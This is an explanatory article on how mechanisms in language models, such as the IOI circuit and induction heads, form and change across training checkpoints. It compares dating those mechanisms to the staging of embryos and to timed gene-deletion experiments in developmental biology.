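# Mechanisms in language models and the stage of training at which they hold

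## Checkpoints, circuits and four things that can happen to a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look for mechanisms in language models, the systems behind chatbots. A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a behaviour, described by its parts and how they interact. For example, researchers have worked out how some models repeat an earlier phrase or pick the right name to end a sentence.

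Researchers usually study mechanisms by taking apart one saved copy of a model. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that most such research looks only at the end of pretraining. But a model changes throughout its training, so a mechanism in the last copy may have been missing from earlier ones or worked differently in them.

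### Steps, tokens and checkpoints

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, millions or billions of numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model predicts the next token over a huge body of text. After each batch, the training program makes a small adjustment to the weights, called a step, to reduce the prediction error, called the loss.

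The number of tokens a model has seen by a given step depends on the batch size. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models built for studying training. Each Pythia step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so step 2,000 falls at about 4 billion tokens and the last step, 143,000, at about 300 billion. Other developers use other batch sizes, so a step number alone means little outside its own run. For example, step 5,000 is about 10 billion tokens in Pythia but 20 billion in OLMoE, a model described below.

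A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Anyone who has the file can run it like a finished model, but developers normally make smaller adjustments to the weights as a run nears its end, and a checkpoint from the middle has missed that stage. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models that completed their own runs of 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints at the same token counts from a run of 160 billion. The checkpoints did consistently worse on both general tasks and mathematical reasoning. A result at 20 billion tokens of a long run is therefore evidence about that point in that run, and weaker evidence about small models whose training was meant to stop there.

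### Finding a circuit in one checkpoint

Most readers would finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this test indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it to study the internal workings of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

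GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. For each token in the text it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which works as a running total. Twelve layers in turn read from this total and add to it. Each layer has two kinds of component. Its attention heads, twelve to a layer, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's position separately. If *x* is the residual stream entering a layer and *h*₁ to *h*₁₂ are the outputs of its heads, the stream after the attention step is

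*x* + *h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*).

Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take out or swap one head's term and watch what happens further on.

In its last step, the model turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. For IOI the useful number is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If the difference is *d*, the model gives "Mary" *e*^*d* times the probability of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

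A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of a model's behaviour on a task. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, and together they carry out a short algorithm:

1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) move this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

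The evidence for such an account comes from interventions. The simplest is ablation, which means removing a component's output or replacing it with an average to see what gets worse. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, since later components may rely on the usual average level of a signal. They instead used averages over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but lose the information about who is who. If replacing a head's output with this average makes the logit difference collapse, the head was supplying something necessary for the task.

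Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on a second sentence, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". They save the output of one head and insert it into the run on the first sentence. If "John" becomes more likely relative to "Mary", that head carries information about which name to choose. A refinement, path patching, changes only what a head sends along chosen routes. Wang and colleagues used it to identify three heads that write the correct name directly to the output: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number gives the layer and the second the head.

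Ablation can understate what a component does in normal operation. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name-mover heads, other heads that normally do little of this work, which they called backup name movers, took over part of it. The 26-head circuit also failed the hardest of their completeness tests, so it is a good but incomplete account of how GPT-2 small does the task.

Path patching by hand is too slow to repeat at many checkpoints, so Tigges and colleagues used an automatic method. It estimates the importance of every connection in the model, then looks for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when activations from a changed sentence replace those outside the circuit. The 80% threshold is a choice, and a higher one would generally give a larger circuit.

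### Induction heads and the 2022 report

The induction head is the best-known mechanism that has been dated to a stage of training. It is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text has mentioned "the Dursleys" once and the model now reads "the Durs", an induction head raises the probability of "leys".

The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "leys" therefore contains the information that "Durs" came before it. When "Durs" comes up again, the induction head uses this information to attend to "leys" and copies it. Induction heads are also part of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where they help to signal that "John" is a repeat.

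Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked these heads through the training of 34 transformers. They tested the heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, so that memorized common phrases could not explain the results. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that token's logit.

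In models with more than one layer the heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Three other things happened in the same window:

- The loss curve showed a visible bump, the only one in the run.
- The models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a nat is a unit of prediction error), and then stayed there.
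- Predictions changed most where text repeated itself. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at finishing "The Dursleys" and worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues tried to test directly whether induction heads caused the improvement, since timing alone doesn't show that. One-layer models, which can't contain the two-head arrangement, showed neither the heads nor the jump. When the researchers altered the design so that a single layer could perform the same function, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. In small models, ablating the induction heads removed much of the ability to use earlier text. The researchers had no ablations and only 15 checkpoints for their largest models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

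Olsson and colleagues considered their case stronger for the period when the heads form than for the end of training, since "a lot could be changing" while the overall score stays flat. A flat score could mean that the mechanism is unchanged or that a new one performs equally well.

The window is an example of a stage, which is a stretch of training marked off by something measurable. In this case, the marker is the appearance of heads that pass a stated test. The formation date of a component or circuit is the first checkpoint at which it passes such a test.

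### The public checkpoint series

Finding out when a mechanism formed during training requires a series of checkpoints, which many well-studied models lack. When Biderman and colleagues surveyed earlier model families, they counted a single checkpoint for GPT-2, so nobody can determine when its head 9.6 began to copy names. Other groups have since trained new copies of GPT-2 and saved hundreds of checkpoints, but those are different runs, and their heads may not match the original's.

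Pythia was the first large series for this purpose. It has models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), with two versions of each size and 154 checkpoints per model. The checkpoints were saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. All models of the same version were trained on the same text in the same order, and researchers can look up exactly which text a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint.

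Pythia has only one run for each size and version, so a surprising result in one model could be an accident of that run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, on the Pythia checkpoint schedule. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights, its data order or both, and in the main PolyPythias runs it changes both. The model card for *pythia-160m-seed1*, from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, also lists runs at 160 million parameters that change only one of the two, so that researchers can separate their effects.

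The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the other main family. *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps. According to Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B* model card, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 50 billion of mid-training, a shorter phase on selected text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released OLMo 3's intermediate checkpoints from every phase of training, including the later phases that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

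Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, describe a related model with a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has 64 small networks in place of one MLP, and only eight of them process each token. *Output Dilution* (2026) counts 244 public checkpoints for this model, one every 5,000 steps.

These series start at very different points, as the table shows.

| Series | Length of pretraining | Step 0 available? | First checkpoint after step 0 |
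|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | 300 billion tokens | Yes | Step 1 (2 million tokens) |
| OLMo 1B, July 2024 version | 3 trillion | No | Step 1,000 (2 billion) |
| OLMo 2 1B, original run | 4 trillion | Yes | Step 10,000 (21 billion) |
| OLMo 2 1B, early re-run | Stops at about 76 billion | Yes | Step 1,000 (2 billion) |
| OLMo 3 7B | Up to 5.9 trillion | Yes | Step 1,000 (about 4 billion) |
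| OLMoE | 5.1 trillion | No | Step 5,000 (20 billion) |

When a model's first public checkpoint comes late, researchers can't tell exactly when the mechanisms already present in it formed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) looked for induction heads in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models of about a billion active parameters. In OLMoE, at least five heads already passed the test at the first public checkpoint, so we can conclude only that they formed at or before 20 billion tokens. They may well have formed in the window that the 2022 report describes, but the earlier checkpoints needed to confirm this are not public.

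Gaps later in a series cause the same trouble. Even Pythia has only one checkpoint, at step 2,000, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, when induction heads form. Xu used fewer Pythia checkpoints, with none between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and acknowledged that this spacing was too coarse to show whether induction heads came before another type of head that appeared in the same interval.

Ai2 has filled one such gap with *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*, a re-run of the first part of OLMo 2 1B's training with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses all 37 checkpoints. The re-run started from the same weights as the original, but Ai2 warns that the two are not identical, because large training runs don't repeat exactly. A mechanism that forms at a given step in the re-run may therefore have formed at a different step in the original.

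Dates also need the name of the phase, because in OLMo 3 the step count restarts with each phase of base training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists separate checkpoints at step 8,000 in the first, second and third phases. "The final checkpoint" is just as ambiguous without the name of its phase.

### Persistence, late formation, turnover and replacement

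Suppose researchers study a model after 300 billion tokens of pretraining. They find that head 8.3 copies "Mary" to the end of the IOI sentence, and that ablating it halves the logit difference. The four invented histories below differ in what was happening at 20 billion tokens, but all lead to the same finding at 300 billion.

**Persistence** means that the same components do the same job at both checkpoints. For example, head 8.3 already copies the name at 20 billion tokens, and ablating it then does similar damage to ablating it at the later checkpoint.

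A mechanism can **form late** in training. At 20 billion tokens, no head copies names, and the model gives "Mary" and "John" about equal logits. Head 8.3 first passes the name-copying test at 120 billion tokens.

**Turnover.** The components that carry out a function change, while the function and its algorithm stay the same. At 20 billion tokens, the model already discards the repeated name and outputs the other one, with head 6.1 doing the copying. Around 90 billion tokens, head 6.1 stops copying and head 8.3 takes over.

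In **replacement**, a different algorithm takes over the same task. At 20 billion tokens, the model outputs whichever name came first. That gives "Mary" here, but it would give the wrong answer if the sentence began "When John and Mary". Later, the model discards the repeated name and outputs the other one. A test that always puts Mary first would show no change in behaviour.

More work on the checkpoint at 300 billion tokens would not tell the researchers which history is true. Testing more sentences or tracing every connection of head 8.3 would only give them a better description of that checkpoint. Tracking the model's answers over training would reveal late formation, because in that case the model would fail the task at 20 billion tokens. But persistence and turnover would look alike, and so would replacement if the test sentences were badly chosen. To tell these three apart, the researchers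 would also have to examine the internals of the earlier checkpoint.

Real circuits have many parts, which can change differently over training. For example, the heads that detect the repeated name could persist while other heads replace the name movers.

The same problem arises in the other direction. A group that found head 6.1 at 20 billion tokens would be wrong about the finished model if it assumed that the mechanism stayed there. A careful group would make a stage-bound claim, which names the checkpoint or stretch of training that the evidence covers, such as "after 300 billion tokens of pretraining, head 8.3 copies the name". "This model uses head 8.3 to copy the name" is a broader claim, because it also covers checkpoints that nobody has examined. The broader claim will sometimes be right. The question is what a finding at one checkpoint allows us to conclude about the others.

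## How developmental biology ties claims to stages

Developmental biologists face the same question with embryos. If a mouse embryo loses a certain gene on one day, an organ may fail to form, but if it loses the gene a day later, the organ may form normally. Biologists who claim that the gene is necessary must therefore state when it is necessary, in terms that mean the same thing in every laboratory.

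### Why embryos have numbered stages

Embryos of the same age can differ widely in development, so Hamburger and Hamilton (1951), in *A Series of Normal Stages in the Development of the Chick Embryo*, sorted 296 chick embryos by their visible form. After six days in the incubator, embryos ranged from just past stage 27 to stage 31 of a series that ends with hatching at stage 46. The rate of development varies with the egg's size and freshness, the incubator's temperature, and the breed. White Leghorn chicks, for example, hatch about a day before Barred Plymouth Rocks.

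According to *Normal Table of Xenopus development* (2022), embryos of *Xenopus*, a frog that many laboratories keep, develop at a speed that depends on the temperature of their water. That temperature varies during the day and between laboratories, so two groups that both examine embryos after 30 hours may be looking at different stages of development.

Hamburger and Hamilton ignored age and size, and told most of their stages apart by features that an observer can see. For the second day of incubation they counted somites, paired blocks of tissue along the back that later contribute to the spine and muscles. Stage 7 has one pair, and each stage after that adds three, up to stage 14. Stage *n* in this stretch therefore has

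1 + 3(*n* − 7)

pairs, which gives 4 at stage 8 and 22 at stage 14. An embryo with five pairs is at stage 8+, and one with six is at stage 9−. A somite counts only when clefts separate it completely from the tissue around it.

Somite counts stop being useful for identifying stages after 22 pairs, when the somites become hard to count and their number varies too much. From stage 15 onward the series uses other features, such as the shape of the limb buds. At stage 20 the wing bud's length along the body wall is 3 to 3.9 times its width from the wall to its tip. By stage 22 the ratio has fallen to between 1.5 and 2. Almost no new structures form shortly before hatching, so the last stages are identified by simple measurements. UNSW Embryology's *Hamburger Hamilton Stages* reproduces third-toe lengths of about 12.7 mm at stage 40 and 20.4 mm at stage 44.

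Embryologists had wanted something like this for over a century. *A history of normal plates, tables and stages in vertebrate embryology* (Hopwood, 2007) begins with Karl Ernst von Baer, who in 1828 called the uneven pace of chick development "a real nuisance for the observer". He looked for the most common course under favourable conditions and named it normal development. From 1897 the anatomist Franz Keibel edited sixteen volumes of "normal plates", with pictures and tables of embryos from many vertebrates. Keibel mainly wanted to compare species and learn about their evolution.

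Experimenters needed something smaller and quicker to use. By the 1920s they were moving tissue from one embryo to another, and they had to say when they had operated and when they had examined the result. Ross Harrison, a zoologist at Yale, had drawings made of selected salamander stages, which he later compared to a few frames from a film. He never finished publishing the full series, but nearly 90 laboratories received copies of the drawings. Hamburger drew up a small table for a frog in 1924 because he wanted to operate at precisely defined stages.

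Zebrafish laboratories have used a series of embryonic stages by Kimmel and colleagues since 1995. According to the philosopher Alan Love's entry *Developmental Biology* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2015), such series let researchers check whether they have repeated an experiment properly, describe embryos to each other unambiguously, predict what will happen next and compare species.

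### A structure that comes and goes

Some structures, such as the chick's first somite, exist for only part of development. The first somite is not yet clearly visible at stage 7, so the single pair of somites that defines that stage is the second in the row. By stage 10 the first somite is breaking up, and Hamburger and Hamilton leave it out of the count from then on. Anyone who examined only much older embryos would have no reason to think it had ever existed.

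The disappearance of the first pair of somites also makes the count ambiguous. A stage 10 embryo has ten pairs. If it gains an eleventh and loses the first, it has ten again, although it has developed further. Hamburger and Hamilton suggested a separate label for such embryos. A count of attention heads can mislead in the same way, since a model may have five induction heads at two checkpoints but not the same five.

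### What a stage leaves out

Embryos at the same stage can still differ, because, as Hamburger and Hamilton warned, features vary independently. For example, the visceral arches, folds that form in the throat region, may lag behind the limb buds in one embryo but not in another. Hamburger and Hamilton compared many embryos at each stage and chose typical-looking ones for their illustrations.

Human embryos raise the same difficulty. The National Museum of Health and Medicine's *Stage 9* gives one to three pairs of somites as the criterion for that stage. The rest of the embryo's development usually matches the somite count, but not always. If we know only that an embryo is at stage 9, we can be sure that it has one to three pairs of somites and fairly confident about its other features. *Discrepancies in Embryonic Staging* (2023) adds that the same body length or somite count can fit several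 human stages, which is why embryologists generally give more weight to an embryo's form.

The anatomist Ernst Mehnert had pressed this objection much harder in 1895. As Hopwood recounts, Mehnert complained that authors picked one embryo that struck them as typical, described its organs and registered the result as a stage. Embryologists who examined many embryos found considerable variation and avoided speaking of stages. Keibel replied that the plates were useful in the laboratory, and that a truly statistical standard would require an extraordinary number of embryos. Keibel's side won in practice, though the variation Mehnert pointed to was real.

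Love describes stages as idealizations, meaning descriptions that deliberately leave out something true. Biologists raise embryos under constant conditions in the laboratory and treat the remaining differences as noise. This makes experiments comparable but hides how development responds to the environment. For example, the caterpillar of the American peppered moth is green on willow and brown on birch. Biologists who fed every caterpillar willow would see only green ones and could easily conclude that the colour was fixed.

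More precise measurement would not remove the problem, because any set of stages has to hold some features constant. Love recommends studying less standardized species and dividing the same developmental process into stages in more than one way. A second set of stages, based on different features, shows variation that the first one obscured.

Both remedies also apply to training. If researchers define a stage by the appearance of induction heads, every checkpoint at that stage will have them, but the heads used to choose between "Mary" and "John" may appear early in one model and late in another. Dividing training by accuracy on the IOI task would group the same checkpoints differently. Both divisions would be valid, but a claim that relies on one of them has been tested only for the features that define that division.

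### Removing a gene on different days

A table of stages records what an embryo looks like at each point. To find out when a gene matters, biologists remove it at different times and compare the outcomes. Dash, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) did this with the mouse gene *Med23* in *The Mediator Subunit, Med23 Is Required for Embryonic Survival*. The gene encodes one part of Mediator, a complex of about 30 proteins that helps cells turn other genes on. *Med23* is active in every tissue of the embryo between days 7.5 and 10.5.

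Embryos that never have a working copy of the gene die at around day 10.5. A day earlier, they have malformed faces, a sparse network of blood vessels in the head, and too few nerve cells in the cranial ganglia (clusters of nerve cells in the head). This shows that embryos need the gene, but gives little idea of when they need it.

For the timed experiment, Dash and colleagues bred mice with short DNA tags on either side of a section of *Med23*. The enzyme Cre cuts out whatever lies between two such tags. These mice made a form of Cre that stays inactive until the drug tamoxifen reaches it, so the researchers could choose the date of the deletion by choosing when to give the drug. A dose on day 5.5 removed the gene by day 6.5. They tried three dates, each time deleting the gene throughout the embryo:

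- **Loss by day 6.5.** The cranial ganglia and the blood vessels both developed abnormally, and the embryos died by day 10.5.
- **Loss at day 7.5.** The embryos were small, but their ganglia and blood vessels looked properly formed at day 10.5.
- **Loss at day 8.5.** The ganglia and blood vessels showed no gross defect at day 10.5, and the embryos survived until birth.

Whether *Med23* is necessary for the cranial ganglia depends on when the embryo loses it. It is necessary if the loss comes by day 6.5, but apparently not if the loss comes a day or two later. Laboratories that each tested only one of these dates would have described the gene differently.

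Together, the three results narrow down when the embryo needs the gene. A deletion is permanent, so each embryo lacks the gene from the chosen day onward. If loss by day 6.5 damages the ganglia and loss at day 7.5 does not, the embryo must have needed the gene at some time in between. The true window may be a little later, because protein that cells made before the deletion can linger.

The damage also takes time to appear. Embryos that lack *Med23* from the start look abnormal only from about day 9, although the critical period seems to come about two days earlier. A researcher who deleted the gene by day 6.5 and examined the embryos the next day might well find nothing wrong with the head. A report of such an experiment therefore needs to give the dates of both the deletion and the examination.

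Dash and colleagues also deleted *Med23* only in the cells that line blood vessels, starting at around day 8.5, and those embryos died at day 16.5 with bleeding and swelling. This is hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which embryos that lost the gene in all their cells at day 8.5 lived until birth, because removing a gene from fewer cells should not do more harm. The tamoxifen treatment may have left the gene intact in some cells, but the experiments don't settle this. At the least, the finding of "no gross defect" at day 10.5 applies only to the ganglia and vessels on that day, and *Med23* may still be needed later.

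### Starting a state and maintaining it

If deleting a gene early in development prevents an organ from forming, the gene was necessary for some step leading to the organ. The finished organ may or may not still depend on the gene. Biologists therefore distinguish initiation (starting a state) from maintenance (keeping it going).

Li, Osuma and colleagues (2020), in *Establishment and maintenance of motor neuron identity via temporal modularity*, separated the two in the roundworm *C. elegans*. They studied UNC-3, a transcription factor (a protein that binds to DNA and turns genes up or down). Certain motor neurons, the nerve cells that drive muscles, contain UNC-3 from the embryo to adulthood. Li and colleagues measured the activity of other genes in these neurons in young larvae, older larvae and adults that had never had a working *unc-3* gene.

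Some genes depended on UNC-3 at every age, including *unc-17*, which the neurons use to send their chemical signal. Without UNC-3, five other genes were as active as normal in young larvae but less active in older larvae or adults. UNC-3 is therefore needed to maintain the activity of these five genes but not to start it.

Li and colleagues could not tell from the mutant worms whether UNC-3 maintains genes like *unc-17*, because low activity in the adult could result from the gene never having come on properly. They therefore let other worms grow up with UNC-3 and destroyed the protein in late larvae and young adults. Fewer neurons then had active *unc-17*, so UNC-3 maintains that gene's activity as well as starting it.

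Something else must start the other five genes. Li and colleagues found that two Hox proteins, LIN-39 and MAB-5, start one of them, *cfi-1*. In worms lacking both proteins, *cfi-1* activity was already very low in the embryo. The Hox proteins and UNC-3 all act through the same stretch of DNA, about 12,000 letters from the start of the gene. When the researchers altered the eight likely UNC-3 binding sites there, *cfi-1* activity was normal in young larvae but then faded. As adults, these worms moved abnormally.

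The Hox proteins still help maintain *cfi-1* activity after UNC-3 begins to act on the gene. Adult worms that lacked all three proteins had less *cfi-1* activity than worms that lacked only UNC-3. Someone who studied only young larvae would conclude that UNC-3 has no effect on *cfi-1*, while someone who studied only adults would find a strong effect and might assume that UNC-3 had originally turned the gene on.

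An ablation at a final checkpoint can lead to the same mistake, because a head that matters at that checkpoint may have become important only after other heads first produced the behaviour.

A protein can also lose some of its roles and gain others. In *Control of spinal motor neuron terminal differentiation through sustained Hoxc8 gene activity*, Catela, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied the mouse gene *Hoxc8* in motor neurons in the part of the spinal cord that serves the forelimbs. In one group of mice, they deleted the gene in the cells that give rise to these neurons, so that the protein was gone by embryonic day 12. In the other group, the deletion took effect around day 14, at least two days after the neurons had formed. They measured the activity of other genes at day 12 in the first group and eight days after birth in the second.

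| Gene | Role of its protein | Early deletion, day 12 | Late deletion, 8 days after birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ret* | Guides growing nerve fibres | Reduced | Unaffected |
| *Glra2* | Part of a receptor for the signalling chemical glycine | Unaffected | Reduced |
| *Nrg1* | Helps to maintain connections with muscle | Reduced | Reduced |
| *Mcam* | Helps cells stick together | Reduced | Reduced |
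| *Pappa* | Secreted protein with a role in muscle development | Reduced | Reduced |

Li and colleagues had introduced the term "temporal modularity" for this pattern, in which one protein controls partly different sets of genes at different ages. The mouse comparison is imperfect because the two groups differ both in when the gene was deleted and in when the measurements were taken. *Ret* may not depend on *Hoxc8* after birth, or *Hoxc8* may already have had a lasting effect on *Ret* before the late deletion.

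When a gene is lost can matter long afterwards. Both groups of mice lacked *Hoxc8* in these neurons as adults, but their problems differed. Mice with the early deletion had a weaker grip, and 64% of them fell off a treadmill within five seconds at 15 cm per second, compared with 29% of normal mice. Mice with the late deletion had a normal grip and struggled only at 25 cm per second, when 43% fell off within five seconds, compared with 17% of normal mice. The late deletion came after the wiring between nerves and muscles was in place. Catela and colleagues think the early deletion disturbed that wiring as well as the later properties of the neurons.

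### How far the comparison with training goes

Training resembles development in the ways that make these methods useful. Researchers can record the order in which a network changes and intervene at a chosen point, and the result may depend on which point they choose. Step counts have much the same weakness as hours of incubation, because they measure how long training has run rather than which stage the model has reached. Token counts are better but share this weakness. The appearance of induction heads is closer to a somite count, because researchers can look for it in any model, whatever its batch size.

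The order of development has very different causes in embryos and in networks. Chick embryos develop in similar ways because they inherit similar genomes, and "normal" means normal for the species. A network starts from random weights and inherits no programme of development, so any regular order has to come from the training text, the design of the model and the training procedure. The nearest thing to a species is a set of runs that share all of these and differ only in their seed, like those of PolyPythias. Stages in embryos are not evidence of stages in training, so experiments have to determine whether such runs pass through the same stages. A later section discusses this question.

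Developers also choose the schedule of a training run. An embryologist can speed up a chick's development by warming the egg, but can't make its limb buds form before its somites. A developer can lower the learning rate, change the training text or begin a new phase at any step. If an attention head's function changes just after one of these interventions, the intervention may be the cause, rather than development that would have happened anyway. Researchers can test this by moving the intervention to a different step and checking whether the change in function moves too.

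Hamburger and Hamilton's series also differs from a checkpoint series in that it combines many individuals. They worked from preserved embryos, so the embryo shown at stage 20 never became the one shown at stage 21, and they examined several hundred to decide what was typical. A checkpoint series follows one model, so researchers can check what a particular head was doing earlier. But a date based on one Pythia run deserves the suspicion that Mehnert had of a stage based on one embryo.

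A researcher can make two copies of a checkpoint, change one head in the first copy and train both on the same text, keeping the original for further attempts. Embryologists cannot do this because no two embryos are identical. Dash and colleagues had to compare embryos that lost *Med23* with different embryos that kept it.

In principle the researcher can also rerun the training exactly. This requires the weights, the running totals that the training program uses to make its next adjustments, the same text in the same order, and hardware that does its arithmetic in a repeatable way. Large runs often don't meet the last requirement, as happened in Ai2's re-run of OLMo 2, so a small difference between the two copies may be accidental. Comparing several pairs of copies would show how large such accidental differences usually are.

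The usual ablation, however, differs from a timed deletion. Wang and colleagues ablated heads in GPT-2 small while it processed a sentence, with its weights fixed. Dash and colleagues removed a gene and let the embryo continue developing without it. To do the same with a model, researchers would have to disable a head at, say, 20 billion tokens, keep it disabled for the rest of training and test the model at 300 billion. Olsson and colleagues altered the design of their transformers before training, which is closer to a mutation present from conception.

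The two experiments can give opposite answers about the same head. With ablation alone, the rest of the model cannot learn to compensate, although existing backup heads may take over some of the head's work. With continued training, other heads can learn to do that work. Living things can also compensate for a missing part. Worms that lacked only LIN-39 had slightly less *cfi-1* activity than normal, while worms that lacked both LIN-39 and MAB-5 had lost most of it.

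Suppose ablating a head at 20 billion tokens ruins the model's answers on the IOI task, but a copy trained further without the head does the task well at 300 billion tokens. The ablation shows that the model relied on the head at 20 billion tokens, and the further training shows that it could still learn the task without the head.

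## How to tell whether two checkpoints contain the same mechanism

Two checkpoints can share a mechanism in one sense but not in another. Their behaviour matches if both answer "Mary" to a prompt that names Mary once and another person twice. Their algorithms match if both reach that answer by the same steps, such as discarding the repeated name and outputting the other one. Their components match if the same attention heads carry out those steps. Researchers can also compare features, which are patterns of activation that represent something recognizable, such as a plural noun.

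Checkpoints that match at one of these levels may not match at the others, as turnover and replacement show. The same head can also have different functions at different checkpoints. Anyone who claims that a mechanism persists therefore needs to say at which level they compared the checkpoints.

### Five kinds of correspondence

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of different models can correspond. With small changes, the list can also be used to compare one head at two checkpoints.

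| Kind | Components of several models | One head at two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job | Does the head pass the same test both times? |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training | When did the head first pass, and has it passed ever since? |
| Positional | They sit at a similar depth | Is the job still in the same layer? |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way | Does the head still read from and write to the same components? |
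| Configurational | They occupy the same region of weight or activation space | Do the head's weights or outputs have the same geometry? |

As Trott points out, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 4.4 in one model doesn't specifically correspond to head 4.4 in another. Within a single training run, head 4.4 is the same block of weights at every checkpoint, but training changes the values of those weights, and we can't infer what the head does from its position.

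Xu's measurements of head 4.4 in Pythia 1B show how the other answers can differ. Xu gave the model 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each containing a pair AB and a later A. An induction head should attend from the second A to B. Xu divided the attention to B by a baseline for the other positions, and counted a head as an induction head if the ratio was at least 50.

Head 4.4 scored 172 at 6.3 billion tokens and 182 at 300 billion, so its function matches at those two checkpoints. It also passed at both checkpoints Xu tested between them, but it had scored only 4 at 1.1 billion tokens. Its geometry changed more than its function. Xu estimated that the head's outputs effectively spread across about 48 independent directions at 6.3 billion tokens and 28 at 300 billion. These scores don't show whether head 4.4 still depends on the same previous-token head. Testing that would require patching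 the path between the two heads at both checkpoints.

### Finding a circuit at every checkpoint

To compare components, researchers need a circuit from each checkpoint. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits at every checkpoint of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores edges, the connections through which one component reads what another has written. It has four steps:

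1. Run the model on a sentence and on a changed version that has a different answer, and save what each component writes in both runs.
2. For each edge, estimate how much the loss on the task would change if the edge carried the signal from the changed sentence.
3. Rank the edges by the size of this estimate, ignoring its sign.
4. Find the smallest number of top-ranked edges that keeps 80% of the model's performance. The search begins with a range from one edge to 5% of all edges, and each test halves the range.

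The estimate in step 2 is

(*a*′ − *a*) · *g*,

where *a* and *a*′ are the sending component's outputs on the original and changed sentences. The gradient *g* is the rate at which the loss changes as the input to the receiving component changes. The model can compute the gradients for all edges together, so the number of runs doesn't grow with the size of the model.

The gradient at a single point can give a wrong estimate of the effect of patching. Suppose that a component's output is a single number *a*, and that the logit difference equals 6*a* until *a* reaches 0.5 and then stays at 3. The original sentence gives *a* = 1 and the changed one gives *a* = 0, so patching lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0. But the gradient at *a* = 1 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two sentences.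 With ten evenly spaced points, five fall where the slope is 6 and five where it is 0. The average is 3, so the estimate is (0 − 1) × 3 = −3, which matches the actual change.

A circuit should also be compared with random sets of components of the same size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this at ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, using EAP-IG scores to find circuits made of whole components and comparing the damage from ablating each circuit with the damage from ablating random sets. On a multiple-choice task about colours, after mid-training, ablating circuits chosen with a generous cut-off reduced accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while ablating random sets reduced it to 38–63%. With a stricter cut-off, ablating random sets did as much damage as ablating the circuits, so the damage was no evidence that the circuits' components mattered more to the task than others.

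### Overlap, recall and precision

Once researchers have a set of heads from each checkpoint, they often compare them by Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. If *A* is the early set and *B* the late one,

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Suppose a search finds induction heads 5.1 and 6.4 early in training and heads 6.4 and 9.2 at the end. One of the three heads found is in both sets, so the overlap is one third.

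This number combines two questions that are better kept apart. Recall is the share of the final heads that are already present early on. Precision is the share of the early heads that will last. Both are one half in this example, because head 6.4 is one of two final heads and one of two early heads. The three measures are related by

1/*J* = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1,

which gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 for the example.

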